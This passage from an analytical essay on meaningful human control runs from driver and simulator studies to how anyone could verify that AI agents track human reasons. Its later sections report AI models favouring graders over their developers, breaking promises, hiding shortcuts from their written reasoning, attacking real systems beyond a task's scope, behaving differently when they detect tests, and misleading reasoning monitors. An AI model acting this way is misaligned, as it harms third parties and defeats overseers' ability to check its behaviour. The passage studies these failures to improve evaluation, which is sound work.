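To assess tracing, the researchers looked at whether drivers knew what they had to do, were ready to step in, and accepted responsibility. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they kept one there. Nineteen said they maintained control and responsibility, but 28 said their readiness to take over depended on the mode. Drivers were typically more relaxed with Autopilot than with FSD Beta, which they trusted less. Some put just enough weight on the wheel to stop the car from reminding them to hold it. Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither mode is fully under meaningful human control.

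The conclusion about tracing goes further than the evidence supports. The researchers examined only drivers, because Tesla assigns responsibility to them. But anyone involved in designing or using the system can meet the tracing condition, so an inattentive driver does not show that nobody at Tesla meets it. The interviews do show that drivers often do not fill the role Tesla relies on them to fill.

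Interviews are also a weak test of tracking, which concerns what a car would do in other circumstances. A driver can describe how her car behaved on the roads she took, but if she has never met a fallen tree, she cannot say whether the car would have stopped for one. The researchers recruited these drivers through online groups, many of them for Tesla owners, and had no recordings from the cars to compare with the drivers' accounts. They considered only safety, and only from the point of view of drivers and the manufacturer, though a pedestrian might have judged the same journeys differently.

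A further difficulty is that people can feel safe in a car that is not tracking their reasons. An earlier analysis of the same interviews, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, classified separately whether drivers felt safe and whether the car had done what they wanted. The numbers of remarks were as follows:

| Driver's feeling | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
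|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |

When drivers said they felt unsafe, something had usually gone wrong, but in about a quarter of the remarks about feeling safe, the car had not done what the driver wanted. One driver said he felt safe because he kept his foot near the accelerator and could quickly override a sudden stop, so he was confident in himself as much as in the car. The 2025 study nevertheless used feelings of safety and trust to judge whether the car had met drivers' expectations, so its results may attribute to the car some of what the drivers did themselves.

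### Drivers in a simulator

Experiments can expose drivers to emergencies they may never have met on the road. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake slower traffic on a two-way road in a driving simulator. The car controlled its own speed and helped to steer. In each of the eight automated trials, it failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened.

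The researchers compared two ways for a driver and a car to share control of the steering wheel. In "haptic shared control", both apply force to the wheel at once, and each can sense the other's force. In "traded control", the car gives up the wheel as soon as the driver applies a little force, and gradually takes it back after the driver relaxes. After each trial, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including one that the car had understood their intentions. Most of the statements were based on the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed.

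Drivers gave this statement lower ratings when they and the car had pushed against each other more. They disliked the car resisting them but welcomed gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go. George and colleagues present these results as preliminary evidence for their method, since the drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft.

The car followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand and had no representation of anyone's intentions, so the rating does not measure whether it tracked them. A driver who happened to prefer that path might have felt perfectly understood. When a motorcyclist survived, it was because the driver had steered away. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which steering wheel helps people make up for the car's lack of responsiveness than about tracking.

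Suryana (2026) brings much of this research together in a doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, and concludes that data on steering and other behaviour can reveal some aspects of tracking but cannot establish tracing. After all, two drivers could steer identically even if only one of them realised that she would have to answer for a crash. In a more pessimistic proposition accompanying the thesis, Suryana claims that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously see the situation as potentially dangerous. If so, a car that tracks reasons better may make tracing worse, because its driver will have less cause to worry. The Tesla drivers who relaxed with Autopilot fit this pattern.

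### A written agenda for AI agents

The owner of an AI office agent cannot take over from it as a driver can by grabbing a car's steering wheel. Baum and colleagues argue that she cannot supervise it by checking each action either. Suppose the research-group leader's agent handles 30 messages an hour for eight hours. Spending a minute checking each decision would take her four hours a day, and she might as well answer many of the messages herself.

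She could look only at overall results, but harm to her students may build up before she notices it. For example, the agent might receive 40 requests for meetings in one week, ten of them from students, and decline 12, including eight from students. It would then have turned away 80 per cent of the students but only 13 per cent of everyone else, even though each refusal looked sensible on its own.

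Baum and colleagues propose that the leader write a *normative agenda*, a document that sets out in advance what the agent should respect. In human organisations, much of this can remain unwritten because an assistant learns the organisation's customs and can ask when something is unclear. An AI agent has not learned those customs in the same way, and nobody can be sure that a conversation will correct its habits.

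The agenda has four kinds of content. The table gives an example of each for the leader's agent, and suggests what might enforce it.

| Content | Example | What might enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep the leader's diary workable | The agent's own dispositions |
| Limits on authority | Never send out unpublished manuscripts | Software that blocks certain attachments |
| Considerations | Students need time with their supervisor | The agent's own dispositions, with help from a monitor |
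| Triggers for asking a human | Ask before refusing a third student in one week | A counter outside the agent |

The leader does not have to think of everything at the start, because she can read the records of what the agent did and revise the agenda. She may discover how much she cares about seeing students only when she notices that they have stopped coming. Or she may find that the agent has forwarded a confidential manuscript to six people, each with a plausible reason to see it, and decide that she wants a stricter rule than her institution's.

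### Making the agenda bind

A document does not control anything by itself. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to make an agent follow its agenda, which they expect designers to combine:

- **Alignment** shapes the agent's own dispositions so that it responds to the reasons in the agenda.
- **Internal containment** builds restrictions into the way the agent reaches decisions, such as a gate that prevents it from using certain tools.
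- **External containment** surrounds the agent with safeguards, such as a closed computing environment, a monitor that raises an alarm, or an automatic handover to a person.

They admit that if none of these can make an agent responsive to its agenda, the agenda is only "articulated intent". Writing down a person's reasons, however carefully, therefore does not bring a system any closer to tracking them unless the agent's behaviour also changes when the agenda does.

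How much this matters depends on the kind of content. Containment can enforce a ban on sending certain files, whatever the agent is disposed to do. A counter with a list of the students can stop the agent before it refuses a third one. Neither needs information about why students matter. But the leader can set up the counter only after she has thought of the problem, and she would need another one for every group that might be neglected, such as part-time staff or people who write in their second language.

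The considerations are harder to enforce from outside because the agent must recognise when one applies. For example, a student might write that there is no hurry but mention further down that her thesis is due on Friday. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models judged moral cases well when the important features were set out for them, but had trouble picking those features out from irrelevant detail. Newer models may do better. Still, a monitor that could reliably spot such messages would need much the same ability as the agent, and somebody would have to make sure that the monitor responded to the right reasons. Containment can therefore reduce the need for alignment here but probably not remove it, which supports the view that tracking depends more on the machine as its tasks become more varied.

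Even an agent that followed its agenda perfectly might not track the leader's reasons. If *g* stands for the agenda, tracking now requires two things: that *g* change when the relevant reasons change, and that the agent's behaviour change when *g* does. Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, which show where either link can break and who should answer for it:

- The leader leaves something important out of the agenda.
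- The technology cannot turn the agenda into a form that the agent can use.
- The agent does not comply with it.
- Nobody properly compares the agent's record with the agenda.

The leader is responsible for what she omits and for careless inspection. The provider is responsible if the technology cannot represent the agenda, make the agent comply, or produce readable records. A leader with an hour to review the records could not use a million machine-written justifications.

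The evidence on compliance so far is discouraging. In tests, besides the false reports of finished work, Shapira and colleagues found agents that obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their computers. If current technology cannot meet their requirements, Baum and colleagues would rather delay high-risk uses of such agents than weaken the requirements.

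Organisations may be tempted to do the paperwork and use the agent anyway. Baum and colleagues call this risk an illusion of control, since a regulator can be satisfied by documents and inspection records even if they don't affect what the agent does. For example, a university could write a thoughtful agenda for an agent and revise it every month, but the agent could behave just as it would have without the agenda.

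## How anyone could show that a trained model tracks reasons

A regulator who wants more than documents has to find out whether the agent would behave differently if the reasons in its agenda were different. The 2018 definition requires responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, so a machine that is aligned only by luck does not meet it.

Nobody can reliably read a large trained model's dispositions from its internal connections. Engineers therefore can't calculate how it will behave in a new situation the way they can calculate from a bridge's drawings how it will carry a new load. Most of the evidence that a model tracks reasons has to come from tests. But tests cover only some situations, and tracking is a claim about all the relevant ones, including those the model has not met.

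### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a university tests the research-group leader's correspondence agent on 3,000 messages and finds no serious mistakes. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰*.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 0.05, so an agent that fails once in 1,000 messages would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in 20. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the university can rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,000, but not lower ones. The agent could therefore make a serious mistake about every four days at 240 messages a day. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean tests is about 3/*n*.

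There are often fewer independent tests than messages. If the university produced its 3,000 messages by rewording 100 messages 30 times each, it may have run little more than 100 independent tests, which would raise the limit to about 3 in 100. The university also needs a separate limit for each kind of case that matters, just as Nozick's conditionals test false alarms and misses separately. If only 30 of the messages came from students in distress, the agent could handle all 30 correctly and still have a failure rate of nearly one in ten for such students.

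All of this assumes that use resembles the tests. Let *q* be the share of real messages that are of a kind missing from the tests. At worst the agent fails on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be as high as

*(1 − q) × 1/1,000 + q*.

If *q* is 1 per cent, this is about 11 in 1,000. More tests of the old kinds would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from *q*.

The machine itself can also cause the conditions of use to drift from those in the tests. In one of Spizzirri's examples, developers train an assistant to get a user's consent before it does anything important. At first, "consent" means that she approves. Later she trusts the assistant so much that she approves things she would once have refused. The assistant would still pass the original test, but her approval is no longer good evidence of what she has reason to want.

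### Changing whose wishes are at stake

Researchers can change the reasons instead of adding situations, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The experiments with self-driving cars changed only the facts. Changing the reasons is especially informative for models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

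Developers try to build a grader that rewards what they want. As long as the grader does that, nobody can tell from a model's behavior whether it is pursuing the developers' aims or only high scores.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two. They studied four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. For each comparison, they made two copies of a version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards code with double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. The second copy's documents reverse this. Both kinds work equally well, so the main reason to choose one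 is that somebody prefers it.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

*gap = (share of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share when the leadership prefers them)*.

If the first copy uses double quotes in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

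The researchers could have stated the preferences in each task's instructions, but a capable model might disbelieve the instructions or take them for a test. The researchers also had to make the grader's and users' preferences conflict, because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing and adopt the style to please them.

Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of programming tasks, although the trend was weak or uncertain on some sets. The gap changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership that did not involve the grader.

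In a more serious experiment, the documents concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In each condition, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The versions broke their promise in the following share of runs:

| Version | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
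|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. Further training had made the model much more responsive to the grader, which someone who tested only this condition would have mistaken for greater honesty. A grader is a program, so what it rewards is a human reason only in so far as the grader reproduces its designers' reasons.

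Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, each deliberately trained to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that this model had learned its aim poorly. That is plausible, since training had moved it towards users, but it means that a small gap in an unfamiliar model would be hard to interpret. They also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

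### What a model writes about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an inspector could look there for the reasons behind their actions. This written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can omit those reasons. In some of the tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent.

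Training can make written reasoning a worse guide. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here means a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not form part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these results:

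- signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent;
- words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent;
- the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the frequency of such words stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. She would also have seen shortcuts mentioned less and less, and might have concluded that the model was taking fewer of them when it was probably taking more. Google uses this episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

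Spizzirri describes the general difficulty with training a system to be transparent when developers take "transparent" to mean that it explains itself clearly. Once the system can produce clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer, an explanation's clarity is no longer evidence of its faithfulness.

### Failing to track facts and failing to track reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied too much on written reasoning when it first investigated a series of accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

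The company at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. If that fully explained the incidents, the models would have failed only to track the facts. In the notation used earlier, *m(w)* would be wrong but *f* might be fine, since attacking a simulated target harms nobody.

To check this, Anthropic restarted models from points in the middle of the incidents, in some cases after editing the evidence in front of them. If a model has the right dispositions and has merely misread the facts, correcting its picture of the facts should change what it does. The company studied three of the incidents in depth:

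| Model | What it took its target to be | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that the exercise allowed it to attack | It attacked much less often after reading clues that nobody had authorised this |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation, despite strong evidence against this | Clearer evidence changed little until it was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Part of a copy of the internet, until it realised that the target was real | It had stopped in the incident, but carried on in most reruns |

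Opus 4.7 did respond to whether it had permission. It wrongly assumed that it had permission and almost never checked. But anyone about to attack a real company has a strong reason to check, and the model did not respond to that reason.

The failure to track reasons is easier to see in Mythos 5. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a building is occupied already has a strong reason not to demolish it. A model that stops only when it is certain of harm gives such risks too little weight.

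The task also seems to have distorted how the model interpreted the facts. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the omitted context included the false statement that everything was simulated, and believing one's instructions is often reasonable. But if Anthropic is right that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, *m* depends on the model's goal as well as on *w*. Better information would then not be enough, because the model would misread that too.

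A single good outcome proves little about whether a model tracks reasons. The internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, as a system that tracked the relevant reasons would, but the reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

People contributed to all four incidents. None of the instructions specified which systems the exercise covered, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the attacks. Its tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. *q* stands for this kind of situation, and no number of other exercises would have revealed what the models did in it.

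### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right, so the result doesn't show that they would harm real people. To learn how a model would treat real people, testers have to make it believe that the people are real without putting anyone in danger.

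Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an exercise in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, deliberately gave models internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the newer models were aware of being tested.

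The two explanations fit the same test scores but predict different behaviour outside tests. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, all real use is of a kind those tests leave out. In the earlier formula, *q* is then 100 per cent, and even if the model passed a million such tests, the university could not rule out any failure rate in use.

Models do reason about oversight or feedback that lies outside the task's scenario, and OpenAI calls this reasoning "metagaming". Its researchers found that metagaming increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games, and they warn that it may not remain visible in what models write.

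That makes it hard to interpret transcripts in which a model voices no suspicion of being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. One of these, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may have found the scenarios more convincing or just written less about its doubts.

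Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that often identified alignment tests correctly, reasoned at length, and still chose the misaligned action. PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of research at that company, reports that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it took a scenario for a game without consequences. A test can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

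The experiments with invented documents avoid part of this problem, because the model acquires its beliefs before the test and the test doesn't have to mention them. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign in their transcripts that the models doubted those beliefs. But when they stated a conflict between grader and users in the task itself, some models recognized that it was contrived. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its right answer came from the disposition the researchers were trying to detect.

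The researchers suggest that their method could measure other dispositions too. For example, a tester could teach one copy of a model that a certain kind of exercise usually has real targets, teach another copy that the targets are always simulated, then compare how the two behave in the same exercise. If both attacked equally often, the model would not be responding to the risk of real harm.

### Evidence from inside the model

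Interpretability researchers study the numerical activity inside a model to find out what it represents and how this affects the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings from Anthropic. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model had mentioned grading. Interfering with Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its scores.

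The second finding is stronger evidence. The first shows only that the model carried information about a grader, which it might not have used. By interfering with the representation, the researchers showed that this information affected what the model did. Showing that a model meets the tracking condition requires this kind of evidence about human reasons.

Such methods can't yet settle difficult cases. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. And when a method finds nothing, it may have missed something.

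Researchers can test a method on a model whose aims are already known. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which four teams investigated a model that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and to hide this. They have since released a similar model so that others can test their own methods on it. If a method finds the hidden aim in nine out of ten such models, then a negative result on a new model is some evidence that it has no hidden aim. That evidence would be weaker if aims that arise by accident in training are harder to find than those that researchers plant.

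### Outside assessors

A developer can demonstrate something to its own satisfaction, but others can verify it only if they can check the evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not explain how "demonstrably" differs from "verifiably", though "verifiably" is naturally read as requiring that others can check. A developer that wants to release a model has a motive to interpret doubtful results favourably, and it chooses which results to publish.

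Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate its four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had found only three incidents. Its staff found the fourth while gathering material for METR, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

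Outsiders can also repeat experiments and choose situations that the developer did not think of. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. Outsiders' independence helps against bias and oversights, but they face the same difficulties as the developer when a model recognises tests or does not write down its reasons.

### When a threshold is enough

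Supporters of the theory could reply that all this demands too much. The tracking condition requires only enough reliability for the purpose, so nobody has to show what a model would do in every situation. Spizzirri says a planned companion paper will prove that no one can guarantee the continued alignment of a model that stops learning after training and that people monitor only through an imperfect measure. Even if the proof succeeds, the condition requires a threshold of reliability rather than a guarantee, so a model could still meet it in a limited domain.

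The reply is convincing for narrow machines. A hospital could run a triage program alongside its doctors for several months without acting on its rankings. The trial would resemble later use because the patients would be real, and the program would have no information that distinguished the two. If the hospital can tolerate one serious mistake in 1,000 rankings, 3,000 cases without one would be enough, as long as it sets separate limits for groups such as small children. The hospital would have to repeat the trial if the program was updated or its patient population changed.

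When mistakes are more serious, the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. The developer could instead add a second safeguard. If an agent fails once in 1,000 actions and a monitor catches 99 of every 100 failures, one action in 100,000 does harm.

This multiplication assumes that the monitor works equally well whatever made the agent fail. Anthropic tested monitors that read models' written reasoning by running them on transcripts of its incidents. They missed the most serious case because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. If an agent's reasoning misled the monitor in half of the agent's failures, at least one action in 2,000 would do harm. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour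 reliably, so a monitor need not share the model's mistakes. But anyone relying on the combined figure first has to test the model and the monitor together.

Test scores are not enough to verify tracking in a general-purpose agent. A regulator could reasonably require failure rates from a sample of real work, with separate figures for the cases that matter most. It could also ask for experiments that change whose wishes are at stake and that use a method that has already found planted aims in other models. People outside the company should be able to repeat the measurements and the experiments, and approval should cover only the stated domain and the version they examined.

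Even this would leave a weak point, because ordinary work rarely puts a model in situations where it could gain a lot by ignoring people's reasons. The research-group leader's agent might answer letters well for a year without coming across the password to the payroll system. That record would justify letting it answer letters, but it would give very little evidence of what the agent would do with the password. The university should therefore not give the agent access to the payroll system until someone has better evidence.
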